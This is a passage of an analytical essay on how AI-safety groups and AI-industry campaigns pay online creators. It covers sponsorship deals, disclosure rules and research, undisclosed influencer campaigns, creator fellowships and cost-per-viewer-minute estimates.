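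Singh's programme involved closer supervision. His team turned research papers into briefs with talking points, images and "narrative hooks", let creators present the material in their own way, and reviewed each video before publication. By late 2025, ten creators had made more than 15 videos, with over a million views in total. Singh named the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and the research group Apart Research as partners whose topics the programme would distribute. He sought up to $55,000 to expand the programme to 100 creators, but had no pledges six days before the deadline.

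The fee depended on a video's views in its first week:

| Views after seven days | Payment |
|---|---|
| 5,000 to 50,000 | $100 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | $200 |
| More than 100,000 | $400 |

A creator whose more startling opening raised views from 45,000 to 105,000 would earn four times as much. The review could catch false statements, but the pay scale didn't reward a careful explanation over an acceptable one. One of Singh's sample videos was about GPT valuing Donald Trump's life at a third of a billionth of an American citizen's. That is a good hook, but viewers can't tell what the number means without knowing how researchers got it. Singh described payment, review and performance tracking in detail, but included no requirement that creators tell viewers about the payment.

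A group can also hire the creator. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) appointed John Sherman, who hosts a podcast about AI extinction risk with over 150,000 YouTube subscribers, to run its public engagement. CAIS planned a network of podcasts and "sub-brands" that would appeal to humour and parental instinct, among other things. Listeners to a show with its own name and style may not realise that a research and advocacy group owns it unless the host tells them.

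CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, offers creators expertise. Its paper *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* reports that the centre advised YouTubers on videos that drew millions of views, including one with more than four million. An adviser can still push a video towards one side, but a creator who ignores the advice doesn't lose a fee.

### Kurzgesagt's contracts

The largest deals on record are with Kurzgesagt, the animation studio behind *The Last Human*. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published three of them:

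| Contract | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | €2,413,800 (about $2.6 million) over two years | Videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, and translations of existing videos |
| March 2022 | €2,658,344 (about $3 million) | Short videos for TikTok and YouTube Shorts, some of them on those topics |
| A later contract | €1,600,000 (about $1.7 million) | More videos on those topics |

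The three contractor agreements total about $7.3 million, or roughly six years of FLI's planned spending on creators. Open Philanthropy usually doesn't publish such agreements. According to its *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation*, Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed the announcement of the first before it appeared. Open Philanthropy lists the second, described in *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*, under global catastrophic risks. It placed the third within its work on growing the community of people who try to reduce such risks, an aim that few viewers of a cartoon about the far future would guess.

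In January 2023 another YouTuber accused Kurzgesagt of making propaganda for billionaires. He estimated that the channel had received $7 million from billionaires' foundations, including the Gates Foundation, and about half as much from fans paying it directly through Patreon. The comparison leaves out income from advertising and merchandise, so it makes the channel look more dependent on foundations than it was. Kurzgesagt published a statement denying that its funders decided what its videos said, and the critic published a rebuttal.

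The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The contracts paid for videos on particular topics, so the foundation influenced what Kurzgesagt covered, but that doesn't show that it influenced the conclusions. Kurzgesagt may have got the contracts because it already made optimistic films about science and the future. Comparing its videos on the same subjects before and after December 2021 would be a better test than adding up the money. A fair comparison would also look at what the videos leave out, since a channel that never criticises longtermism can be accurate in every video and still give its audience a one-sided picture.

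### ControlAI, Hank Green and Sabine Hossenfelder

The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million views, and ControlAI's other paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer gave "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" as an example of the titles ControlAI's partners use.

YouTube's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* describes a sponsorship as generally promoting the sponsor's message without building it into the content. The SciShow deal doesn't fit that description well and was closer to a commission, because AI was both the cause of the sponsor, ControlAI, and the subject of the episode. Viewers can skip a mattress ad in a video about volcanoes, but they couldn't as easily separate ControlAI's interest from the science in this episode.

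Green's defence is that his viewers hear several sides. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is a reasonable answer for people who follow both channels, but someone who saw only the SciShow episode might never learn of Green's doubts.

The blogger behind fromjason.xyz complained that Green's argument about AI safety sounded like what Sam Altman and other technology executives tell Congress. On this view, talk of extinction serves regulatory capture, in which large companies use new rules to shut out competitors. The charge is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's main demand, a prohibition on the technology that the largest companies are trying to build. Zvi adds that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, which would be odd if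 they were trying to promote the idea. But a company could want rules that suit it and still prefer its staff to keep quiet, so his point is stronger evidence against a coordinated marketing plan than against a commercial interest in regulation.

In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular YouTube channel, said someone had offered her money to cover AI risk using prescribed sentences and references. How bad such an offer is depends on where the sentences would appear. Sponsors commonly write the copy for marked advertisements, but if the same sentences appeared in a scientist's own analysis, viewers would think she had weighed the evidence and chosen the words herself.

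It is more worrying for a sponsor to prescribe a creator's references than to prescribe their wording. People watch a science channel partly because the presenter has read more widely than they have and picked out the best evidence. If the sponsor picks the evidence, the selection can mislead even when every citation is genuine, and viewers can't tell from a sponsorship label what was left out. A sponsor could avoid this problem and still check a script's accuracy by pointing out mistakes and leaving the creator free to cite anyone.

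### The rules on disclosure

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires people who endorse a product to clearly disclose any connection with the seller, such as payment, that could affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. They don't have to disclose a connection the audience would expect.

YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels* separately tells creators to declare sponsorships, endorsements and other commercial relationships by selecting a button when they upload, which puts a label at the start of the video. An earlier version, *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*, specified that the message would stay on screen for ten seconds. Using the button doesn't satisfy the FTC. Terms.Law's *Sponsorships, Affiliates & AI* (2025) explains that the creator must still disclose the deal clearly in speech or on screen, especially when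 the brand features throughout the video. Instagram requires a paid partnership tag, and TikTok may limit or remove promotional posts whose creators leave its disclosure setting off.

Regulators and platforms designed these rules for people selling things. A group that supports or opposes a new law may have no product to sell, and the FTC has limited authority over nonprofits and political speech. YouTube's term "commercial relationships" clearly covers a sponsored episode, but it is less clear whether the term covers a two-year grant to a studio. So a creator who takes $500 for a segment may have a clearer duty to disclose it than a channel that gets most of its budget from one foundation.

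Viewers also learn little about the payer's interests from a label. Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic, and the industry's campaign groups argue that safety regulation would favour that company. Viewers wouldn't learn this from the name of a foundation that supported a video.

### What disclosure does to an audience

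Most experiments on disclosure concern brands. Sophie Boerman, Eva van Reijmersdal and Peter Neijens (2012) showed people a television programme containing sponsored material, with a three-second notice, a six-second notice, or none. Either notice helped viewers recognise the advertising. Only the six-second notice made them feel more critical of it, which in turn made them less favourable towards the brand.

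Many people miss a label. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) gave 242 people an online article that was really an advertisement, and varied the position and wording of the label. Fewer than one in ten recognised the article as advertising. More people recognised it when the label used plain words such as "advertising" than when it used vaguer ones, and those who recognised it tended to think less of the article.

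Creators can avoid much of this loss. In an experiment with a sponsored blog post, Yoori Hwang and Se-Hoon Jeong (2016) found that a simple disclosure made the blogger seem less credible, but a disclosure that also said the opinions were honest did not. Creators can easily add such a statement, though readers usually can't check whether it is true.

Disclosure can also change how the paid person behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected people to discount their advice. The guessers did discount it, but not enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to $18, and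 they ended up worse off than guessers who were told nothing about the adviser's pay.

These results support early, plainly worded labels, but they don't show that a label solves the problem. They also explain why a payer would want to avoid one. If disclosure makes a message less persuasive, groups that disclose their payments are at a disadvantage to groups that hide them. The size of that disadvantage is uncertain for AI risk. People can test an advertisement's claims about a shampoo by trying it, but they can't test a claim about extinction that way, so they may rely more on the presenter's independence.

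### The industry's campaigns

Companies and investors who oppose AI regulation also pay creators for help. Build American AI is a "dark money" group, meaning a political nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

In spring 2026 a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. That is more than 12 times the top fee in Singh's programme. The details are public because the agency approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid political influence, and she wrote about it in WIRED. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, an agency employee described the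 aim as subtly shifting public debate.

Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as a person frightened of AI and posted an image of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home. If the connection is right, this was worse than an unlabelled advertisement because it attributed violent language to the group's opponents. Earlier, Johnston had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge, and that it had dismissed the vendor.

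Philip Dowdell described a larger and mostly undisclosed operation in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by the Midas Project in November 2026. He found more than 80 influencers on X promoting at least two dozen sets of AI-related links. Many of the linked articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Dowdell attributed the campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks, sign-ups and donations.

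His evidence came from the links:

1. A reader who clicked on an influencer's shortened link passed almost instantly through an address at mycreator.studio, which recorded the creator and the campaign.
2. The reader then arrived at the article. Many of the final addresses included a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and none named another source without also naming Urban Legend.
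3. In 2021, links from a domain that WIRED had identified as Urban Legend's were already passing through the same address.

Dowdell also found the firm's terms, which promised creators fees for tracked responses, in an archived copy of its software from 2023. One influencer, who had posted more than 100 of these links, publicly invited others to sign up with Urban Legend and become paid influencers.

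This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns and good evidence that the influencers were working for money, though a creator whose link produced no clicks might have earned nothing. The evidence about who the clients were is much weaker. One post was marked as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI. Nvidia stood to gain from several of the campaigns, but Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* noted that nothing conclusively links the company to the posts. Urban Legend declined to comment to Model Republic and appeared to change how its links worked after hearing about the findings.

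Some of the articles were probably advertisements too. The website Trending Politics had filed four of the five it contributed as sponsored. Upward News, which sells articles to advertisers, published an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours. A reader could therefore follow a paid recommendation to a paid article and mistake them for two independent opinions.

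### Judging both sides alike

Fernandez's principle that people should follow rules they would want their opponents to follow applies easily to money. Viewers should learn who paid while they are watching, and a creator should be free to choose the evidence and disagree with the payer. Safety groups can't reasonably demand this of Build American AI but excuse a friendly creator because the cause is important, since the industry's supporters also believe their cause is important.

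By this rule, the unlabelled posts that Model Republic traced are the worst of the sponsorship cases, because readers couldn't tell they were advertisements. FLI does much better on disclosure, though its priorities favour creators who already agree with it. Open Philanthropy published its contracts with Kurzgesagt, so journalists and critics can examine them, but this does little to inform someone watching a video. Singh's plan needed a disclosure rule. An offer like the one Hossenfelder described would fail even if the video carried a large label, because the sponsor would be choosing the evidence. It would avoid this problem only if the prescribed material stayed inside a marked advertisement.

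On the available evidence, the AI industry looks considerably worse than safety groups, but the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI safety, did much of the investigating. Nobody has published an equally thorough search for unlabelled posts by creators paid by safety groups. Three of the articles in Urban Legend's campaigns took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI, and whoever paid to promote them deserves the same criticism as those who paid to promote the others.

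### The charge of manufactured opinion

Sacks has accused the safety movement of buying public opinion on a far larger scale. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks drew on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She puts the total at more than $1 billion and concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

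Weiss-Blatt's total of $1 billion is plausible if it covers many years. DT Next's *Future-proofing* cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million in a year on reducing existential risk from AI. Most safety spending goes to technical work, such as finding out how AI systems reach their decisions, so Sacks mischaracterized the total when he called all of it "propaganda money". The three Kurzgesagt contracts and all the grants that Rational Animations reported add up to less than $12 million, or just over 1% of the total.

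As evidence that the money worked, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for this gap to show the effect of a few donors. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which published the same figures, put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than the dangers the donors emphasise. The Seismic Foundation's finding that extinction came last among the public's worries supports him, and suggests that the donors did not create the public's main fears. Adelstein also said that the organisations on the map share a vocabulary but don't necessarily coordinate. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson answered that the foundation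 supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also sees enormous potential benefits. That describes its aims but doesn't show how its grants have affected public debate.

Later events make paid messages look even less important. In September 2026, posts about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got over 100 million views on X in a day. Obsolete argued that if money could buy that kind of response, the AI industry would have a better image.

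Weiss-Blatt's point about concentration still matters when creators disclose their funding. Suppose someone watches five channels that describe AI as an extinction risk, and each correctly discloses a grant from a different small programme. The viewer will probably think the five are independent. If one donor funds all five programmes, that donor helped decide which voices the viewer would hear, and the viewer can't learn this from the disclosures. The creators may all be sincere and their arguments may be good, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

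## Which audiences are missed, and the training of new creators

Few creators have published figures on who watches them, but most of those figures show that almost all viewers are men. A donor who funds five channels may therefore be paying to reach the same kind of viewer through each one.

### Who watches

About 96% of the Doom Debates audience is male, according to figures Shapira gave the Frame fellows. Libsyn's *Digital Engine*, an undated listing for advertisers, reports a 95% male audience for the YouTube channel of the same name, which covers science and AI and gets around a million views per video. Three quarters of the channel's viewers live in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia.

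Communicators are mostly guessing when they assume, as they often do, that their audience is young and technical. Fernandez's impression is that the viewers of Robert Miles and AI in Context are technical men of about thirty, but the AI in Context team said at the end of 2025 that it had no good data on who was watching. Digital Engine's median viewer is 39, which isn't especially young, though this figure is rough because the listing shows no viewers under 18 or over 64, which is hard to believe of such a popular channel. Neither channel's figures cover education.

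The figures for men and women may be off too. Rozhon (2025), who makes videos about algorithms for the channel Polylog, found that YouTube counted only 2.5% of his viewers as women. He noted that women may be less likely to state their sex, and that YouTube may guess wrongly when people don't. He still took the figure as correct and tried to explain why he had 39 male viewers for each woman:

- About four in five people in computer science are men, which gives four men for each woman.
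- He guessed that men in science and technology are two to four times as likely as women in those fields to watch videos about them.
- Audiences tend to match the sex of the host, which he thought could multiply the ratio by another 1.4 to 2.
- Men who visit YouTube spend 54 minutes a day there, and women 40.

Multiplying these gives between 15 and 43 men for each woman. Several ordinary causes could therefore produce an almost entirely male audience without anyone trying to exclude women.

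A recommendation system can add to the imbalance. Suppose 80% of the people who would enjoy an AI video are men, and the system knows only a person's sex. If it has to show the video to either a man or a woman, it will be right most often by choosing the man every time, rather than 80% of the time.

Shapira told the fellows that he wasn't doing anything specifically to attract women, but expected more of them to come as the show grew and booked more famous guests. Popularity may not be enough to attract them. Ash, Galletta and colleagues found from tracking data that young men accounted for nearly 90% of viewing and listening time for *The Joe Rogan Experience*, the largest American show of its kind. One fellow suggested that Shapira interview more women. He was open to it, but said the few women available for such debates get a lot of requests.

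Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, has a very different audience. She told the Washington Post, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that about 70% of her audience were women, with some in East Africa and the African diaspora. She mostly discusses AI in relation to work.

### What worries everyone else

Indifference does not seem to explain why women are missing from these audiences. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reported that women were 2.2 times more concerned about AI than men, without specifying exactly what the ratio compared. The figure comes from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People on lower incomes were also more worried than average. Across the whole sample, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

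Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, explained how Seismic divided the public into groups. Participants placed themselves between two opposing statements on each of 15 subjects, and a statistical model sorted people with similar answers into 20 segments. Seismic singled out five whose members were unusually worried about some aspect of AI, or thought it threatened their jobs, and were also more likely than most to take political action. The paper concentrated on two:

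- Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated and use AI a lot. They worry mainly about their own jobs and finances.
- World Guardians, about 31 million people, are somewhat older and better off. They worry more about society than about their own jobs, and prefer traditional television news.

Existing AI channels probably already reach some of the Tech-Positive Urbanites. World Guardians are the larger group, but a campaign that relies on YouTube and TikTok could miss many of them.

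The Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) later published a version of the survey for Sweden. Swedes were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. They were also more negative than people in the first five countries had been a year earlier, which could reflect a difference between countries or a change in mood over the year.

Seismic and its partners also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.

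Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A test like this only ranks messages against each other, so one of the 18 would have come last even if all of them had made people want to act. With only three messages per theme, a single message can also shift a theme's average. One line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about neutral. The test also didn't require anyone to sign anything. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics, so the winning theme may produce less political pressure than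 its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk did poorly partly because people are reluctant to think about death and partly because they have nothing in their own lives to compare it with. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The test also came before the events of 2026 made AI danger more familiar.

They recommend starting with concerns about jobs and children, then using public pressure to win general rules, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They accept that such a campaign could stall after winning something minor, like age limits for chatbots. The strategy also has an honesty problem, because a supporter who joins to protect jobs may not know that the organisers are mainly worried about extinction. Gleiberman makes a similar complaint about how effective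 altruism used global poverty.

### Why the messenger matters

The same message can be more persuasive from one source than from another. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but attributed them to different sources. An article about nuclear submarines, for instance, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. More students changed their minds when they trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

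Similarity between speaker and audience can also help, though looking similar may not be enough. Marcella Alsan, Owen Garrick and Grant Graziani (2019) randomly assigned Black men in Oakland to Black or non-Black doctors. The two groups chose about the same number of preventive tests before meeting their doctors, but afterward the men with Black doctors chose considerably more. A video can show viewers someone like themselves, but they can't talk with that person as the men did with their doctors.

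Research on elections since the 1940s, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, has likewise found that opinion leaders strongly influence voters in their own communities. None of these studies concerned AI, and the Seismic test did not vary the messenger. A good experiment would have a make-up creator, a union official and an AI researcher read the same script to randomly chosen viewers.

Some people who work with AI safety groups think the usual messengers make it harder to persuade the public. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI, told Transformer that the people warning that AI might kill everyone also use it more than anyone else CJ knows. CJ thought this made the public distrust them as part of Silicon Valley. Training outsiders is an attempt to avoid this distrust.

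### Two ways to train creators

The two programmes of 2026 gave their fellows very different instructions.

| | Frame Fellowship | Plz Don't Kill Us |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11, from more than 150 applicants | Nearly 60 |
| Length | Eight weeks | One month |
| Support | Funding, studio space and mentors | Free housing, visiting experts and internet celebrities |
| Required output | 60% of their content about AI's effects on society | One short video a day |
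| Subject | Could be automation at work or the risk of catastrophe | Could be anything |

*The Frame Fellowship*, an advertisement for the programme, promised flights, housing, meals and a stipend. At least one successful applicant still asked for travel and basic living costs on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. The mentors included Robert Miles and the people who make AI in Context, Species and Doom Debates. Seven of the fellows were women, and most of the group were new to AI safety vocabulary.

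In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, Singh called the first round a success. He cited 260 pieces and an estimated 7 million views, and reported that 60% of the fellows (six or seven people) later got funding or contracts from groups such as FLI, ControlAI and Seismic. Mateus De Sousa's average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000. Michael Trazzi organised a protest outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that Singh said drew more than 200 people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a crowd of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

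The average was about 27,000 views per piece, but one or two hits could account for most of the views. Singh published nothing on who watched or what they learned. The results also don't show how much the fellows would have grown anyway, since Frame had picked the most promising people from a large pool. The later contracts show that AI safety organisations liked the fellows' work, but not that it reached new people. Frame has enough applicants that it could admit some of the borderline ones at random and compare their audiences a year later with those of the borderline applicants it turned away.

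Singh's first lesson was to focus on inputs, such as making more videos and getting quicker feedback, and let outcomes follow. This makes sense when view counts depend so much on luck, but a creator can make more videos for years without learning whether viewers understand them.

For its second round, the Frame Fellowship chose several people with established media careers, including a former CNBC correspondent and a journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN. The fellows who work with organisations such as CAIS and Apart Research will probably understand the research better as a result, but audiences may see them as less independent.

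Plz Don't Kill Us accepted any video of at least 15 seconds that wasn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". Two of its organisers, Fernandez and Aella, a writer and sex worker, tried hard to persuade the fellows they did not have to discuss AI. They hoped some fellows would build loyal audiences of their own and be able to help in a future emergency. Another organiser, keltan, also hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising.

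The organisers have not published any overall results. Transformer reported that a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, got more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes. This was the programme's biggest success on AI, and it made a common complaint about AI look weaker by correcting false claims about how much water data centres use. The most viewed video on the programme's feed was a joke about a friend who texts her ex-boyfriend. Avalon Warren, who has over 1.3 million followers and mostly covered hair, make-up and fashion, posted about the break-in at Hugging Face. Her post is close to what the organisers wanted, but it doesn't show whether her followers were interested or whether she will keep covering AI.

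The programme also chose from a narrower range of people than its mix of make-up artists and comedians suggests. Nearly every fellow Transformer's reporter asked had applied because of Aella. The application form included a crude sexual question, which keltan said let people rule themselves out before they arrived and were shocked. The question probably put off some of the people best able to speak to churchgoers or grandparents, even though participants aged 65 and over were especially responsive to Seismic's messages about children.

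### When a camp becomes indoctrination

"It's really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp," Fernandez told Transformer. He thought organisers would create an indoctrination camp by accident unless they worked to avoid it. Fellows who admire the organisers have a reason to agree with them, and fellows at Plz Don't Kill Us also lived on site for a month and met a series of speakers worried about extinction.

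Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking existential risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the programme's videos and saw none that made that argument.

That silence has at least three possible explanations. The organisers may have picked people who already agreed, the fellows may have been persuaded by good arguments, or they may have kept their doubts to themselves to fit in. The application form asked for each person's view of AI, so the organisers could investigate by asking fellows the same question anonymously at the end of the month and again six months later. If most fellows agreed from the start, selection is the likely cause. If many became worried during the camp and stopped worrying after they went home, social pressure is more likely.

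Some programmes openly select people for their beliefs. The Center for Humane Technology's *Emerging Voices in AI and Society Fellowship* looks for people who understand AI harms as predictable products of business models and incentives. That requirement is at least clear to applicants and critics. Frame's 60% rule sets a subject without requiring a conclusion, but its fellows could see that many of the organisations that could fund them afterwards were worried about AI.

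Letting fellows post about anything reduces the pressure to repeat a script, but doesn't give them a reason to doubt it. They would have more reason to doubt it if respected sceptics taught for as many hours as the people worried about extinction, or if the organisers paid for a good video that argues against their own views.

Organisers also have a practical reason to want fellows who can disagree with them. Tyler Alterman, a fellow who spent the 2010s working in effective altruism, told Transformer that if a star like Ariana Grande joined such a programme, the sudden change would alienate many of her fans. A make-up creator who starts to sound like her mentors could similarly lose her followers' trust.

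## Counting what attention costs

A donor who wants more people to hear about AI risk can pay for a creator bootcamp, a sponsored episode or a cinematic film. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, Abramovitch and Chen tried to compare such projects using a common measure, starting with video because the data were easiest to get. Abramovitch believed this was the first public attempt of its kind. They followed the example of GiveWell, which publishes its calculations so that donors can change the assumptions.

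The two had a stake in the answer. In his introduction, Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among the most popular projects on Manifund, the crowdfunding site he helps run, and that the site might do more in that area.

### The formula

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM). A viewer-minute is one minute of one person's watching time, and the adjustment multiplies it by three judgements:

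QAVM = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

| Factor | What the evaluator judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Audience quality | How valuable it is to reach these viewers | Usually 0.1 to 100, where a random person anywhere in the world is 1 |
| Fidelity | How well the video gets its message across, and how important that message is | Usually 0.01 to 10, where Robert Miles's average video is 1 |
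| Alignment | How close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants viewers to hear | −1 to 1 |

An evaluator who would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of a Miles video would give the first video a fidelity of 1/4. An evaluator who most wants viewers to take up safety careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video calling for a pause an alignment of 0.5.

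Suppose 100,000 people click on a ten-minute video and watch a third of it on average. That makes about 333,000 viewer-minutes. With an audience quality of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.75, each minute counts as 1.5, so the total is 500,000 QAVM. If the video cost $2,500, it produced 200 QAVM per dollar.

Abramovitch collected views and lengths with a script. He used creators' own watch-time data when they sent it, and otherwise assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. He counted unpaid work as a cost, at the salary the creator could have earned, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. He estimated that The Cognitive Revolution had cost $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so subtracting its income tripled its score. A channel that broke even would have a net cost of zero and an infinite score, even though it might have no use for a donation.

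He concluded that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. The best scores went to Species and The Cognitive Revolution, which earn money from their content, and to well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. He compared the good channels with other ways to buy attention:

| What a dollar buys | Abramovitch's estimate |
|---|---|
| A good AI safety channel | 150 to 300 QAVM |
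| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 viewer-minutes |
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | About 8 viewer-minutes |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | About 8 viewer-minutes, or 24 QAVM if mainly American viewers count triple |

The first row includes all the quality weights and the others mostly don't, so the table exaggerates the gap. Abramovitch also considered basing audience quality on income, which would count the average American as about seven random people. At that weight, the Super Bowl advertisement would produce 56 QAVM per dollar instead of 24.

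The gap is still large when minutes are unweighted. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, advertised a fellowship for creators by promising about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, which it called "attention arbitrage". That is 15 times what a dollar of promotion on YouTube buys, and Abramovitch's advertising figures leave out the cost of making the advertisement. Successful videos seem to attract attention for much less money than advertising does, whichever weights one uses.

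The number 150 means little by itself, because it depends on the units. Chen suspected that using a random member of humanity as the standard viewer inflated the scores. If the average American counted as 1, the range for good channels would fall to about 21 to 43. A reader suggested replacing Miles's videos with Anthropic's as the standard for fidelity, since Anthropic's show what the public would hear if nobody funded independent creators. Either change would multiply every channel's score by the same factor, without changing the ranking.

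### A film at eleven cents an hour

80,000 Hours has published enough about its AI 2027 film to calculate viewing time per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. Messinger put the total cost at about $160,000, including staff time, and the watch time at 1.4 million hours, or 84 million viewer-minutes. That is about $0.11 an hour, or 525 viewer-minutes per dollar.

Even this simple figure depends on how one values staff time. Aric Floyd had told Abramovitch that the total cost was $126,000, which works out to 667 viewer-minutes per dollar.

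The value of an hour of watching is much less certain. Messinger compared it with an hour of reading on the 80,000 Hours website. Video viewers are less likely to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and they probably engage less deeply, but more of them would never have found the organisation otherwise. She thought a video hour could reasonably be valued at anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of a reading hour.

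| Film | Cost per hour watched | Adjusted cost at 1/3 | Adjusted cost at 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | $0.11 | $0.34 | $34 |
| MechaHitler | $0.42 | $1.25 | $125 |

The second row uses Messinger's totals of $174,000 and 419,000 hours, though she gives the cost per hour as $0.39. She wrote that even at 1/300 the cost was towards the lower end for programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. 80,000 Hours as a whole spent $10.38 million in 2024 for about 579,000 hours of people's time with its material, or about $18 an hour. That average includes career advice and a job board, where a single hour can lead directly to a job. So $34 an hour may well be acceptable, but $125 is harder to defend.

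Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The campaign's results generally met or beat expectations, and the newsletter list doubled from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. But an internal analysis then suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users cheaply enough. 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million and moved its effort towards unpaid content, beginning with video, before it knew whether its films attracted the right people.

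### Creators check their scores

The first version of the ranking put Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips of interviews at 18 QAVM per dollar. Trazzi objected within a day that Abramovitch had underestimated his viewer-minutes by a factor of about ten. He also said he had used only four weeks of a $2,000-a-week grant, so the cost was $8,000, not $24,000. He calculated 389 QAVM per dollar.

Abramovitch defended the cost estimate and raised it to $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and his unpaid weeks also had value. If unpaid time didn't count, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Trazzi accepted this for the sake of argument. With 4.15 million viewer-minutes, the clips then came to 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

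Trazzi described the original 18 as adjusted in one comment and as unadjusted in another, so the jump to 389 probably came from the data and the treatment of unpaid time, not from a change in the quality weights. Abramovitch weighted a minute of the clips at 0.1 and Trazzi weighted it at 1, which made a further tenfold difference. At 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, Abramovitch's weight gives 16 QAVM per dollar, below a Super Bowl advertisement, while Trazzi's gives 160, the level of a good channel.

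Trazzi chose a higher weight because most of his watch time came from clips lasting two minutes or more and 61% of his audience was over 35. He first set fidelity at 0.9, but another commenter, Neel, doubted that anything on TikTok could deserve so much, since most viewers are idly scrolling. Trazzi then halved the score, partly because he had noticed that Abramovitch gave long technical podcasts only 0.5. The correction was sensible, but he made it without any new information about what viewers had understood, which shows how loosely these scores connect to anything observable.

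The other corrections were just as large:

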